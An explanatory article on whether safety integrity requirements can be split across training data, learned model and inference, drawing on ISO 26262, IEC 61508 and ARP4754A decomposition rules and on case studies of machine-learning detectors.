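# Can safety requirements be apportioned across training data, learned model and inference?

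## Integrity levels and the three stages of a machine-learning system

Functional safety is the engineering of equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as the controller for a train's brakes or the software that fires an airbag. Engineers rarely have single parts as dependable as the whole system must be, so they apportion a safety requirement by dividing it among several parts. Machine learning introduces three unfamiliar kinds of part: the training data, the model fitted to those data, and the running system that applies the model to new inputs. Whether engineers can apportion a safety requirement across these three depends on what they mean by apportioning, and on some older ideas about hazards and faults.

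### Hazards, requirements and levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for industry in general. ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles, and civil aviation has a separate family of documents. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. In a report for the US road-safety regulator, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards and found differing definitions of a hazard. Aviation engineers say "failure condition" where others would say "hazard".

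*IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) uses a pedestrian crossing as an example. The hazard is moving traffic on a road that people need to cross. A safety function is what equipment does to reach or maintain a safe state despite a hazard, which here means giving pedestrians and drivers separate turns. Safety requirements specify what the function must satisfy. For instance, the signals must never show "go" to pedestrians and drivers at the same time, and traffic must stop long enough for the people who use the crossing, including slow walkers, to get across.

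Real products need many more requirements than that. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) followed the early steps of ISO 26262 for a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard was too little steering correction, so that the car leaves the lane or the road. The team derived 5 safety goals for the vehicle and 47 functional safety requirements, which they sorted by the part that has to meet them, such as the control module, lane sensors, power supply or communication links.

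Besides its content, a requirement has an integrity level, which grades how much rigour engineers must apply to the safety function. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) of IEC 61508 runs from 1 to 4 and depends on how much risk the safety function has to remove. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of ISO 26262 runs from A to D. An analyst grades each hazard for severity in three steps, for exposure (how often the dangerous situation comes up) in four, and for controllability by the driver in three. In the full table of combinations, which Lohn (2020) reproduces in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, only the worst grade on all three factors gives ASIL D, and each step of improvement on any factor lowers the level by one until no level remains. An airbag that goes off unprompted is rated ASIL D, while the loss of both rear lights is rated ASIL A. Lohn adds that some functions will move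 up the scale as cars become more automated, because the driver will be less available to take control.

Aviation uses the Development Assurance Level (DAL), which is set by severity and runs in the opposite letter order, from E up to A. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into classes and gives each class an allowable average probability per flight hour. A catastrophic condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have a probability of about one in a billion or less and must never result from a single failure.

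| Scale | Field | Lowest to highest | What sets the level | Associated failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | General industry | 1 to 4 | Risk reduction needed from the safety function | Below 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) to below 10⁻⁸ per hour (SIL 4) |
| ASIL | Road vehicles | A to D | Severity, exposure, controllability | Roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour (A) to 10⁻⁸ per hour (D), in Lohn's comparison |
| DAL | Aviation | E to A | Severity of the failure condition | About 10⁻³ per flight hour (minor) to 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) |

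Fowler, citing the notes to the standard, stresses that a SIL is not a property of any system or component. The loose phrase "SIL 3 sensor" can therefore only mean a sensor good enough to support safety functions up to SIL 3. Likewise, no dataset is SIL 2 in itself, though one might be good enough for a particular function at SIL 2.

### Why rigour governs some faults and numbers govern others

Treating an integrity level as just a failure rate, as the last column of the table suggests, is roughly right for hardware but not for design mistakes, because hardware and designs fail in different ways.

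Relays fail randomly as they wear out. Some of a thousand identical relays will fail this year, and nobody can tell which, but testing a large batch gives a failure rate. A systematic fault is one that people have built in through the specification, the design or the data. An example in the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, is a design error that makes a system fail on a particular combination of inputs. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, which takes its wording from an ISO technical report, systematic failures occur with probability 1 once certain conditions are met. If a braking program divides by zero at one exact wheel speed, every copy will do so every time the wheel reaches that speed, so a spare computer running the same program would not help.

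A failure rate like the relay's therefore has little meaning for such a fault. The aviation software standard DO-178C, as quoted by Lohn, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Engineers can instead look for the mistake before the product ships, and look harder where the consequences are worse. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to show with adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. Its guidance allows this approach where a system has too many states for exhaustive testing, and ties the rigour of the work to the severity of a malfunction. Van Eikema Hommes likewise concluded that severity alone can serve as the measure of risk for software.

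Safety engineers therefore use numerical targets to limit random hardware failures and levels of rigour to limit systematic faults. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that in aviation the two are linked only through severity. A function whose failure would be worse receives both a stricter DAL and a lower permitted probability, yet engineers have divided the probability among hardware items only. The difference matters for apportionment because probabilities can be combined arithmetically. An engineer can add the failure probabilities of three parts in a row, or multiply those of two independent backups. There is no comparable way to combine a thorough code review with a less thorough one, so the rules that allow engineers to split a level between parts are conventions that need their own justification.

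### From data to a running model

Safety engineers have mostly started with the kind of machine learning that is easiest to control, supervised learning that ends before the product enters service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group drawn largely from the aircraft, railway and car industries, covers only this kind. A convenient example to follow through the stages, taken from Pai, is a camera system that warns a taxiing aircraft's crew when the aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

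The first stage is the training data. For a detector of this kind, people gather images and label them by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The result is a list of pairs, each an input x with the answer u that a person has judged correct. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists what goes wrong here: boxes may be missing, badly placed or wrongly named, and the collection may omit whole conditions of use.

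The second stage is the learned model. Developers choose a family of functions, here a neural network with a certain layout, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that this process leaves behind. Approximation error arises because even the best function in the chosen family may differ from the true relation between inputs and answers. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, and the function that fits the sample best need not be the best one overall. This error is therefore present in the weights but originates in the data. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm stops at weights that are good but not the best.

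The developers then fix the weights and install the model. Inference covers running the learned model on new inputs, together with the hardware, code and settings around it. In Pai's system, one piece of software converts the camera's video into a sequence of images, the network outputs a detection or none for each image, and further code confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection. The conversion software is meant to make the images in service consistent with the kind used in training, so even the design of the code around the model depends partly on the training data.

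Delseny and colleagues note that data determine the behaviour of a learned algorithm, whereas instructions determine that of a classical one. The National Academies committee treats the data as the component's specification, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Its report mentions a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as a sign of a bear, a fault that a reviewer could miss even after reading every line of the program.

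A large language model goes through the same stages, but each is more complex. Developers first pretrain a network on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This needs no human labels because the text itself contains the right answer. Alignment training follows, using much smaller and more carefully prepared datasets, such as example answers written by people or ratings of which of two replies is better. This is meant to make the model do what users ask and decline requests it should decline. Data collection and training alternate over several rounds, and developers often use one model to write or grade the data for another.

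Inference also involves more for a language model than for a sign detector. The input includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, the conversation so far and perhaps documents the system has looked up. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and feed the results back as input. A company can change how such a product behaves in an afternoon without changing the weights.

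### Systematic errors that still have a probability

A trained network with fixed weights is a fixed function, so the sign detector always returns the same answer for the same image, whether right or wrong. Its errors are therefore systematic by the definition above, and one might expect them to be addressed through rigour alone, as software errors are.

Pai argues that they can have a probability all the same, because the inputs vary even though the function does not. Write p(x) for the probability that input x turns up in service, and let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The probability of failure is the sum over all inputs:

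P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

Suppose a detector misses every sign with a low sun behind it and no other sign. At an airport where 2 approaches in 100 meet that glare, its failure probability is 0.02. At another where 10 in 100 do, the same detector with the same weights has a failure probability of 0.10. The probability comes entirely from how often the glare occurs, so it describes the model and its place of use together. The National Academies committee reports a familiar case from medicine, in which an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

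On this basis, Pai includes the detector's poor performance alongside random hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to combine the probabilities of separate causes. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The step seems sound, but it depends on knowing p(x). Pai notes that this distribution may be unknown, in which case engineers have to rely on a test on representative samples instead. The comparison with a worn relay is also incomplete, because a second copy of the detector will miss the same sign as the first, while a second relay of the same make will probably still work on the day the first one fails.

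Most language-model products choose each token partly at random from the probabilities that the model computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The formula still works if e(x) is the probability of a harmful reply to prompt x. The weights and settings determine that probability. A prompt that draws a harmful reply nine times in ten will do so from every copy of the model running with those settings, so the underlying fault is systematic even though each reply is partly random.

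### Three meanings of apportionment

Required failure rates help explain the wish to apportion safety requirements. Lohn calculated that a classifier handling ten images a second would have to classify 99.999997% of them correctly to stay within one failure in a thousand hours, if every misread image counted as a failure. In aviation, that failure rate is associated with only minor effects. He concluded that safety has to come from how engineers combine fallible parts into a system, since integrity levels apply to functions and individual parts need not meet them alone.

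"Apportioning" can mean three different things here, and someone who must catch an early train could practise all of them.

- Decomposition replaces one requirement by redundant requirements at lower integrity levels, each able to achieve the safety goal alone and placed on sufficiently independent parts: the traveller sets two cheap alarm clocks in place of one excellent clock, and either is enough.
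- Derivation works out what each step must satisfy for the whole to succeed, with no lowering of the level: the clock must ring by five, the taxi must come by half past, and the drive must take no more than twenty minutes.
- Budgeting sets a numerical limit on failure and divides it into shares: the traveller accepts missing one train in a hundred, and allows half of that for the clock and half for the taxi.

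Only decomposition allows parts to be developed with less rigour. It also has the most demanding condition, which is that the parts must be independent, because parts that share something like a power supply can fail together. The lane-centring study used derivation, and none of its 47 requirements is easier to meet because the others exist. Budgeting produces shares that add up to the total, but they can be hard to defend. Fowler calls the early division of failure rates between safety functions somewhat arbitrary and wants engineers to review it once they know the physical design.

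The question is which of these an engineer may do when the parts are training data, learned model and inference. A developer who has removed dangerous material from the training data may therefore want to test the model less strictly or install a weaker runtime monitor, and would need decomposition to justify either.

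## What the decomposition rules allow and require

A carmaker that wants to develop one part of a safety system with less rigour has to follow Part 9 of ISO 26262. In the standard's first edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), every safety goal has an ASIL, and each requirement derived from the goal inherits that level by default, down to individual pieces of hardware and software. To develop elements at lower levels, engineers decompose requirements into redundant ones. An element can be anything from a subsystem to a software module.

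A requirement can be decomposed only if each new requirement meets the original by itself and the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show this independence by analysing how the elements might fail together. They must also consider each original requirement separately, so a pair of elements can qualify for one requirement but not for another.

### The permitted splits

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
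|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

QM stands for quality management. A QM requirement has no ASIL, and a company's ordinary quality procedures may be enough for the element that implements it. The letter in brackets is the level of the safety goal, so B(D) marks a requirement that engineers may implement with ASIL B methods even though it serves an ASIL D goal. That letter stays the same when a requirement is split again, so C(D) can become B(D) and A(D), but never B(C) and A(C). Engineers may always choose higher levels than the table gives.

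If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in every split add up to the level they replace. Because ISO allows repeated decomposition, an ASIL D requirement can become two at B(D) and then four at A(D), if all four elements are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone.

Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures, and engineers must still integrate the elements and test them together at the original level. If a team splits an ASIL D requirement into two B(D) requirements, it may write and review each program with ASIL B methods. It must still test the pair with ASIL D methods and compare the calculated hardware failure rate with the ASIL D target, which is about 10⁻⁸ per hour in Lohn's comparison. The split saves the team only some of the work of keeping systematic faults out of each element.

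If the elements turn out not to be sufficiently independent, both requirements and both elements inherit the original level. A team that had planned on two ASIL B elements must then bring both up to ASIL D, when without decomposition it might have needed only one ASIL D element.

Identical copies usually fail the independence requirement. ISO accepts duplicated devices or software as grounds for a lower level only if an analysis shows that they are independent enough, or that their common causes of failure lead to a safe state. Two programs on one processor may also be less separate than they appear, so engineers who decompose at the software level have to check independence across the whole system. In general, they cannot lower the level of a component that chooses or switches between channels, since a fault there can defeat both channels.

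The current (2018) edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* keeps the clause on decomposition and extends the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. It also has annexes with example architectures and a framework for identifying dependent failures. ISO has listed this edition for revision since July 2024.

### A parking brake and its monitor

An electric parking brake shows how a valid split works. A small motor clamps the rear wheels when the driver presses a switch. If the brake engaged at motorway speed, the wheels could lock and the car could spin. Suppose the hazard analysis therefore leads to an ASIL D requirement that the parking brake shall not engage while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

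The controller is a microcontroller with a good deal of software. It reads the switch, holds the car on hills and releases the brake when the driver pulls away. The engineers add a monitor, a simple circuit with its own wheel-speed sensor, which cuts the power to the brake motor whenever the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. They can then write two requirements:

- The controller shall not command the brake to engage above 10 km/h. QM(D)
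- The monitor shall keep the brake motor without power above 10 km/h. D(D)

Either the controller or the monitor is enough to prevent braking at speed. If a software fault makes the controller call for the brake at 100 km/h, the motor has no power because the monitor has cut it. If the monitor has failed and leaves the power on, a correct controller still won't call for the brake. FS-Micro's *Article #56*, on a Japanese functional-safety blog, describes the same arrangement for a microcontroller whose "on" signal must not reach an actuator while the car is moving. According to the post, the arrangement is commercially attractive because the company can keep using microcontroller software that it developed conventionally.

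ISO recommends that when engineers split a requirement between a function and the mechanism that guards it, they give the highest resulting level to the guard, which is generally smaller and less complex. This is why the monitor has the higher level here. The monitor and controller could also be at C(D) and A(D), or both at B(D). In every case, even at QM, the controller must have its own safety requirement. A design doesn't count as a decomposition if it relies on the monitor alone and doesn't specify what the controller must avoid.

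If the controller and the monitor in this example shared a wheel-speed sensor, a sensor stuck at zero would make both treat a moving car as parked. The second condition would then fail unless the engineers could deal with the sensor separately, for instance by developing it to ASIL D.

The same hardware fails for another requirement, that the parking brake hold the car on a slope, because the monitor can only cut power to the motor, which does not clamp a wheel. The monitor could even create a hazard by cutting the power too readily. Where switching an element off cannot prevent the violation, ISO requires engineers to show that the independent elements will be available when needed. On a slope, that could mean a second device able to hold the car, such as a lock in the transmission. An ordinary brake pedal that works electronically has the same problem, because shutting the system down does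 not stop the car.

### Front wheels, rear wheels and one control unit

Ward and Crozier (2012) examined in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262* how engineers can apply the technique correctly at the requirements and design stage. One of their examples is invalid even though it follows the table of permitted splits. The example is a car with four-wheel steer-by-wire, in which no shaft connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Sensors read the position of the steering wheel, an electronic control unit (ECU) turns the reading into commands, and separate actuators steer the front and rear axles. The example illustrates a principle and does not represent a real design, according to the passage quoted by sakurai (2020) in *Article #302*, one of a series of Japanese blog posts about the paper.

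The original requirement, at ASIL D, is that a failure of the road-wheel actuation must not leave the vehicle without directional control. The faulty decomposition splits it in two:

- The front actuation shall provide directional control according to the ECU's commands. C(D)
- The rear actuation shall provide directional control according to the ECU's commands. A(D)

The rules allow D to be divided into C plus A, but this split breaks both conditions. *Article #303* (Sakurai, 2020) explains that neither requirement meets the original one alone. If the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels can hardly keep the car on course, however well they follow their commands. The two axles also depend on one ECU, so a wrong command from it could misdirect both.

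A second ECU would fix only the lack of independence. The front wheels could still jam, leaving the car out of control. A valid split would need something closer to two separate motors on the front axle, each strong enough to steer the car if the other failed.

The two faulty requirements are reasonable in themselves, since both axles do have to follow their commands. They are an example of derivation, which never lowers the level, so the front and rear requirements should both have stayed at ASIL D. Their levels were lowered as if the design's parts were redundant, but the parts work together and cannot replace each other.

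Ward and Crozier's next example starts from the requirement that a failure in the steering-wheel sensing must not give the ECU a wrong indication of where the driver wants to go. The design has three redundant sensors, and the paper applies decomposition twice. Under ISO's table, the first step could split D into B(D) and B(D), and the second could split one B(D) into A(D) and A(D). Unlike the axles, the three sensors all measure the same thing, so one can, at least in principle, replace another.

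Ward and Crozier trace such errors partly to the name. They call "ASIL decomposition" an incorrect term and prefer "requirements decomposition". sakurai (2020), in *Article #299*, quotes their account of a question they often heard, in which someone has an ASIL D goal and asks "now how can it be decomposed into ASIL B elements?" The question assumes that the levels of elements add up, as if two ASIL B sensors in one box made an ASIL D sensor. Ward and Crozier hold that the lower level must follow from an argument about requirements and architecture. Engineers first establish what must remain true for the car to be safe, then whether one element could ensure it without the other, and only then can they determine what level the element needs. sakurai finds the same confusion in Japan, where engineers who want a cheaper element assign it a low level and leave out the argument.

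The point also fits Fowler's reminder about SILs: a component has no level of its own for engineers to split.

### Adding elements together under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the parent standard for general industry, works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with elements of known quality and work out what the combination can support, which the standard calls synthesis. The standard measures this quality as systematic capability, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) defines systematic capability as confidence that an element's protection against systematic faults meets the requirements of the corresponding SIL, as long as people use the element according to its safety manual. A temperature sensor rated SC 2 therefore has enough systematic capability for a SIL 2 function.

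Two elements of capability N may count together as N + 1 if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one can make the safety function fail only when it coincides with a systematic fault in the other. The second condition matches ISO's rule that each requirement must suffice alone.

Engineers can take this step only once. Reeve gives three combinations as examples:

- An SC 1 element with an SC 2 element counts as SC 2.
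- Three SC 2 elements count as SC 3.
- Two SC 3 elements with an SC 2 element also count as SC 3.

The group can be at most one level above its weakest element, however many elements it has. In the first and third examples, the group reaches only the level its best element already had.

Redundancy can add more levels for hardware than for systematic capability. A third relay can still work after two others have worn out, but a third design may contain the same misunderstanding as the first two. Another of Reeve's examples has three elements in parallel, and the best hardware among them is suitable for SIL 2. Because the safety function would survive the failure of any two elements, the hardware rules add two levels and allow SIL 4. The weakest systematic capability among the three is SC 2, which can rise only to SC 3. The lower limit applies, so the subsystem is suitable for functions up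 to SIL 3.

Suppose a chemical plant needs to measure pressure for a SIL 3 function and installs two identical SC 2 sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown. The calculated probability that both will wear out may be low enough for SIL 3, but the pair's systematic capability remains at SC 2 because both sensors have the same design faults. Two SC 2 sensors of different designs can together count as SC 3 if there is enough evidence that they are independent.

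Different designs may still share a cause of failure. *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a page by the safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes the standard's suggestions for achieving independence: different approaches to the same result, different types of equipment, no common power supplies or other services, and no common maintenance or test procedures. The page disputes the claim that diverse devices make systematic failures unlikely, and treats verification and validation as more reliable. This doubt seems fair, because if a plant engineer specifies the wrong pressure range, sensors from two different makers will both have that wrong range, even though neither maker made a mistake.

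Even a justified step to N + 1 meets only part of what a SIL requires. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that still uses the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, lists three separate requirements: the design must tolerate enough hardware faults, systematic faults must have a negligible effect, and the calculated reliability must lie within the range for the SIL. The credit for combining elements applies to the requirement on systematic faults and does not change the reliability calculation.

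### Failure sets in aircraft

Aircraft makers follow ARP4754, a guideline from the engineering society SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE. They start with a failure condition, such as the loss of all wheel braking on landing, and identify the combinations of faults that could cause it. Each combination is called a functional failure set. The FAA's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation on the draft of revision A, defines the set as a single member or a specific group of members whose anomalous behaviour leads to the failure condition. The behaviour may come from a random failure or a systematic error, and the members may belong to different systems.

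Suppose that losing all wheel braking would be catastrophic and that the aircraft has a normal and a backup braking channel. Either can stop the aircraft, so the failure condition occurs only if both fail, and the two channels form one set with two members. For a catastrophic condition, ARP4754A gives two options where the members are independent:

- One member has DAL A. The others have whatever level their own worst effects call for, but at least DAL C.
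- Two members have DAL B. Any others again have the level that their own effects call for, with DAL C as the minimum.

The brake designers can therefore develop one channel at A and the other at C, or both at B. For a hazardous condition, the next class down, the options are one level lower, either B and D or both at C. Adding a third or fourth member does not lower the levels of the first two any further.

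A failure set may also have a single member. If both braking channels ran the same control program, an error in that program could disable both, so the program would be a failure set on its own and would need DAL A, even if the channels around it were at B. Engineers therefore find shared parts when they list the sets, before anyone has claimed a reduction.

ARP4754A distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if they rest on different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not affect both. Items, meaning pieces of hardware or software, are independent if their developers worked separately enough to avoid making the same design error. Two braking functions with different requirements may justify DAL B for each function, but software that both use still needs DAL A.

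In a large aircraft, one item can belong to many failure sets, and a level that satisfies one set may be too low for another. In *DALculus*, Bieber, Delmas and Seguin formalized the allocation rules and built a tool that helps safety specialists check an allocation or look for a better one. SAE has since issued ARP4754B, and a summary by the training company AFuzion, *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, lists changes to level assignment among the updates.

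As in ISO 26262, the reduction applies to rigour and does not change the numerical targets. Airbus made this distinction in a comment on a 2016 rule proposal, which the European regulator EASA published. Airbus wanted the guidance to recognise credit for system architecture and to state that assigning a development assurance level is not a safety objective. The numerical limit for a catastrophic condition therefore still applies to the loss of all braking, whichever option the designers choose.

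### How much the schemes give for redundancy

| | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 | ARP4754A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the credit applies to | Requirements | Elements | Members of a failure set |
| Pairs that can support the highest level | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), D(D) + QM(D) | SC 3 + SC 3 | A + C, B + B |
| Lowest level allowed in such a pair | QM | SC 3 | C |
| Credit for further parts | Yes, by repeated splitting | None beyond one step | None for the first two members |

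The schemes disagree most about whether many low-integrity elements can together meet a high requirement. Four independent elements at the lowest ASIL can, in theory, support an ASIL D requirement. Four elements at SC 1 count as SC 2. In aviation, a set of four members whose combined failure would be catastrophic needs either one member at DAL A or two at DAL B, and none of the others may be below DAL C. In the brake monitor example, a carmaker may leave the controller at QM, whereas an aircraft maker with a comparable catastrophic condition would have to develop the controller to at least DAL C.

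None of these figures comes from multiplying probabilities, and for hardware the multiplication would give a much larger credit. If two independent parts fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour and nobody repairs them during a life of T hours, the average rate at which both are lost is roughly

λ₁ · λ₂ · T

If two parts each fail once in a million hours and have a life T of 10,000 hours, the rate at which both fail is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. In Lohn's comparison, that would take a pair of ASIL A parts to ASIL D, but ISO lets such a pair support no more than ASIL B. sakurai points out that people often leave out T and square the failure rate, which gives a number per hour squared instead of a failure rate.

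The smaller credit suits systematic faults, because two designs may contain errors that the same conditions trigger, and engineers seldom know how likely that is. But this doesn't establish that one level is the right amount. Two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Ward, Jesty and Rivett (2009), in *Decomposition Scheme in Automotive Hazard Analysis*, objected that such concepts had appeared in standards "without any justification" and proposed a more rigorous scheme. The sum behind ISO's table also doesn't explain why C with A should protect a driver as well as B with B. The splits are best understood as agreed limits on how far engineers may relax their methods once they have shown that the design is redundant.

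The three schemes largely agree on what counts as redundant. If a part can defeat the safety function by itself, its required assurance level can't be reduced, however good the other parts are. In aviation's terms, a chain of three steps that must all succeed has three failure sets with one member each, so every step needs DAL A if the failure would be catastrophic.

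## Whether the stages are redundant parts or successive steps

Training data, learned model and inference appear to form a chain in which every step must succeed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers may decompose a safety requirement only between parts that can each achieve the safety goal alone.
2. A training dataset takes no action.
3. A learned model is a product of its data, and it does nothing until a computer runs it.
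4. Inference executes that model, so it depends on what the model has learned.
5. The stages are therefore successive steps, and the lower levels that decomposition allows are not available to them as such.

The first premise comes from the standards. The parking brake example suggests testing the others by removing one part and checking whether the rest still keep people safe. Without the brake's controller, the monitor still keeps the motor unpowered on the motorway. In a pedestrian detector, the remaining parts cannot make up for a missing one. The model cannot be trained without a dataset, and detection needs both the trained weights and a computer in the car to run them.

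The dataset has its whole effect during training, and the errors the model learns from it remain in the weights. It is therefore still part of the chain, even though deleting it after training would change nothing in the car.

The third premise needs a small qualification, because developers also choose the network and the training method, and they often start from an existing model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a stop-sign detector whose developers take a network from an autonomous truck and train it further. The finished weights therefore depend partly on the truck's data. The earlier training adds a step to the chain, but it doesn't give the car a second way to detect a stop sign.

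ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, divides the process at the same points. Its three stages are data acquisition, the induction of knowledge from data and human expertise, and the processing that generates outputs. Training belongs to the second stage and inference to the third. The report warns that a well-designed dataset does not guarantee a model with the intended behaviour, because errors can arise during training.

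### Tolerance, testing and checks

One objection is that training tolerates some bad data. Suppose a random 5% of the pedestrians in the training images are unlabelled. Most similar images are still labelled correctly, and the algorithm reduces its loss by following the majority. A flaw in the data is then dangerous only if training fails to compensate for it, so data and training might look like redundant parts that must both fail before there is any danger.

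The smoothing works only if the data are mostly right. If the labellers leave out every pedestrian with an umbrella, the majority label for those pedestrians is wrong, and even an algorithm that works perfectly will produce a model that ignores them. Training has no other source for the right answer ("What is not in the data cannot be learned", ISO/IEC, 2024), so it cannot achieve the goal alone.

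Tolerance is useful in derivation, where it can justify a looser requirement on the data, such as a permitted percentage of wrong labels. The developers would still have to show, with the full rigour of the original level, that the errors stay within that percentage and are scattered.

Independent testing has a stronger claim to be a redundant part. Suppose one training dataset in ten has a serious gap, and testers using their own images find nine in ten of these gaps. Only one product in a hundred then goes on sale with such a gap, and the same calculation applies to two redundant parts. But if the gap is a lack of pedestrians with umbrellas, every car with that model may miss such pedestrians on every wet day. The parking-brake monitor can act each time the controller makes a mistake, whereas the testers finished months earlier and cannot correct the model's mistakes on the road.

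Testing is therefore a barrier in the development process and not a runtime channel. It makes a fault less likely to reach the road but does not protect against one that does. Integrity levels already account for testing, since a higher level requires more thorough testing. A team that relaxed its work on the data because the testing was thorough would be counting that testing twice.

Testers can also overlook the same things as the developers. In back-to-back testing, engineers compare the answers of different versions of a system. ISO/IEC caution in TR 5469 that if the versions are trained on data from the same source, the comparison will probably not reveal whether the data cover every safety-relevant scenario. Paterson and colleagues want verification data that developers have not used, with extra examples of difficult but realistic conditions. In Hawkins (2025), *Use case application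 of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, people who took no part in development create these data.

The last objection is that the running system may include a separate check on the model. In Hawkins's example, software in front of the network can reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, and the car can then go into a safe state. This helps when the camera is damaged, but the network can still miss the sign in a sharp image, so the check cannot meet the whole requirement alone.

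A check that could do so would be a further channel, and the requirement might then be decomposed between the check and the entire path through the network. Suppose a carmaker could justify splitting an ASIL D requirement into QM(D) for the network's path and D(D) for an independent emergency stop. The dataset, the training and the running of the network would then all serve the QM(D) requirement and share its lower level. Lowering the level for the data therefore requires a redundant channel, and the model cannot be that channel because it learned from the data.

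### From a crossing to a set of images

Engineers instead derive requirements for the stages from the system's safety requirements. The best-known method is AMLAS, from the University of York, which Paterson and colleagues set out in full. It produces a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. They translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, then into requirements on data, and then train, verify and deploy the model. A problem at any step can send them back to an earlier one. The method is mainly for supervised learning that ends before the product enters service, and its developers set aside generative models such as language models.

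In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) applied a five-stage forerunner of AMLAS to one requirement, that a self-driving car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car's operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend it to work, limits it to UK roads in daylight but allows for variable weather.

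The team first worked out what the object detector had to do to meet the requirement. By the time the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector has to identify the pedestrians on or near it, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss an object in no more than one frame in five. The team took 50 metres as the distance needed to brake comfortably from 60 km/h, with the car losing about 20 km/h each second. But a car braking at that rate stops in 25 metres, and 50 metres is how far it would travel in the same three seconds without slowing down. If this is an error, it is on the safe side, but it still matters because the team's requirement on the distances shown in the training images depends on the 50-metre figure.

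At this point the requirements would suit any kind of detector. The team next made them specific to machine learning, then compared them with JAAD, a public dataset of videos recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

| Requirement on the detector | What it demands of the data | What JAAD offered |
|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians from 50 m | Images from a sufficient range of distances | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
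| Miss an object in at most 1 frame in 5 | Correct labels for all pedestrians | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Place pedestrians within 50 cm | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian | Little information on how anyone checked the boxes |
| Work throughout the operational design domain | A sufficient range of weather, light and pedestrians | Rain and snow, but no fog and nobody running |
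| Cope with defined component failures | Images that show the effects, such as a scratched lens | None |

The dataset met the requirements on the camera's resolution and position. It failed others because it had no pelican crossings, a common British type with pedestrian-operated lights, and no people with umbrellas or visible disabilities. Someone looking only at the dataset's size would miss these gaps.

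Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector and measured its miss rate, averaged over settings that produce more or fewer false alarms. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. The detector was therefore weakest on small figures, which are usually the distant ones it has to find in time. The lack of distant pedestrians in the data may have contributed, but small objects are hard to detect anyway, and the study did not separate the two causes.

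The derived requirements showed the developers that JAAD was unsuitable for this car and what was missing, which a general instruction to collect plenty of varied data would not have done.

But filling the gaps is harder than adding a part to a machine. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the measure for each risk so that it does not interfere with the others, and they can test it separately. ISO/IEC TR 5469 points out that this does not work when the measure is training data. If developers add foggy images to reduce one risk, they cannot be sure how the model will change, and it may behave differently in rain. They have to recheck the earlier requirements after each addition. So even two portions of one dataset, each aimed at a different hazard, are not separate parts in the way decomposition requires.

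### From the images to the car

The pedestrian study covered only data and training. Paterson and colleagues follow their stop-sign detector through the remaining stages as well. Their main requirement is that the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames with a sign within 80 metres. Two other requirements limit false alarms and position errors. Hawkins uses the same example.

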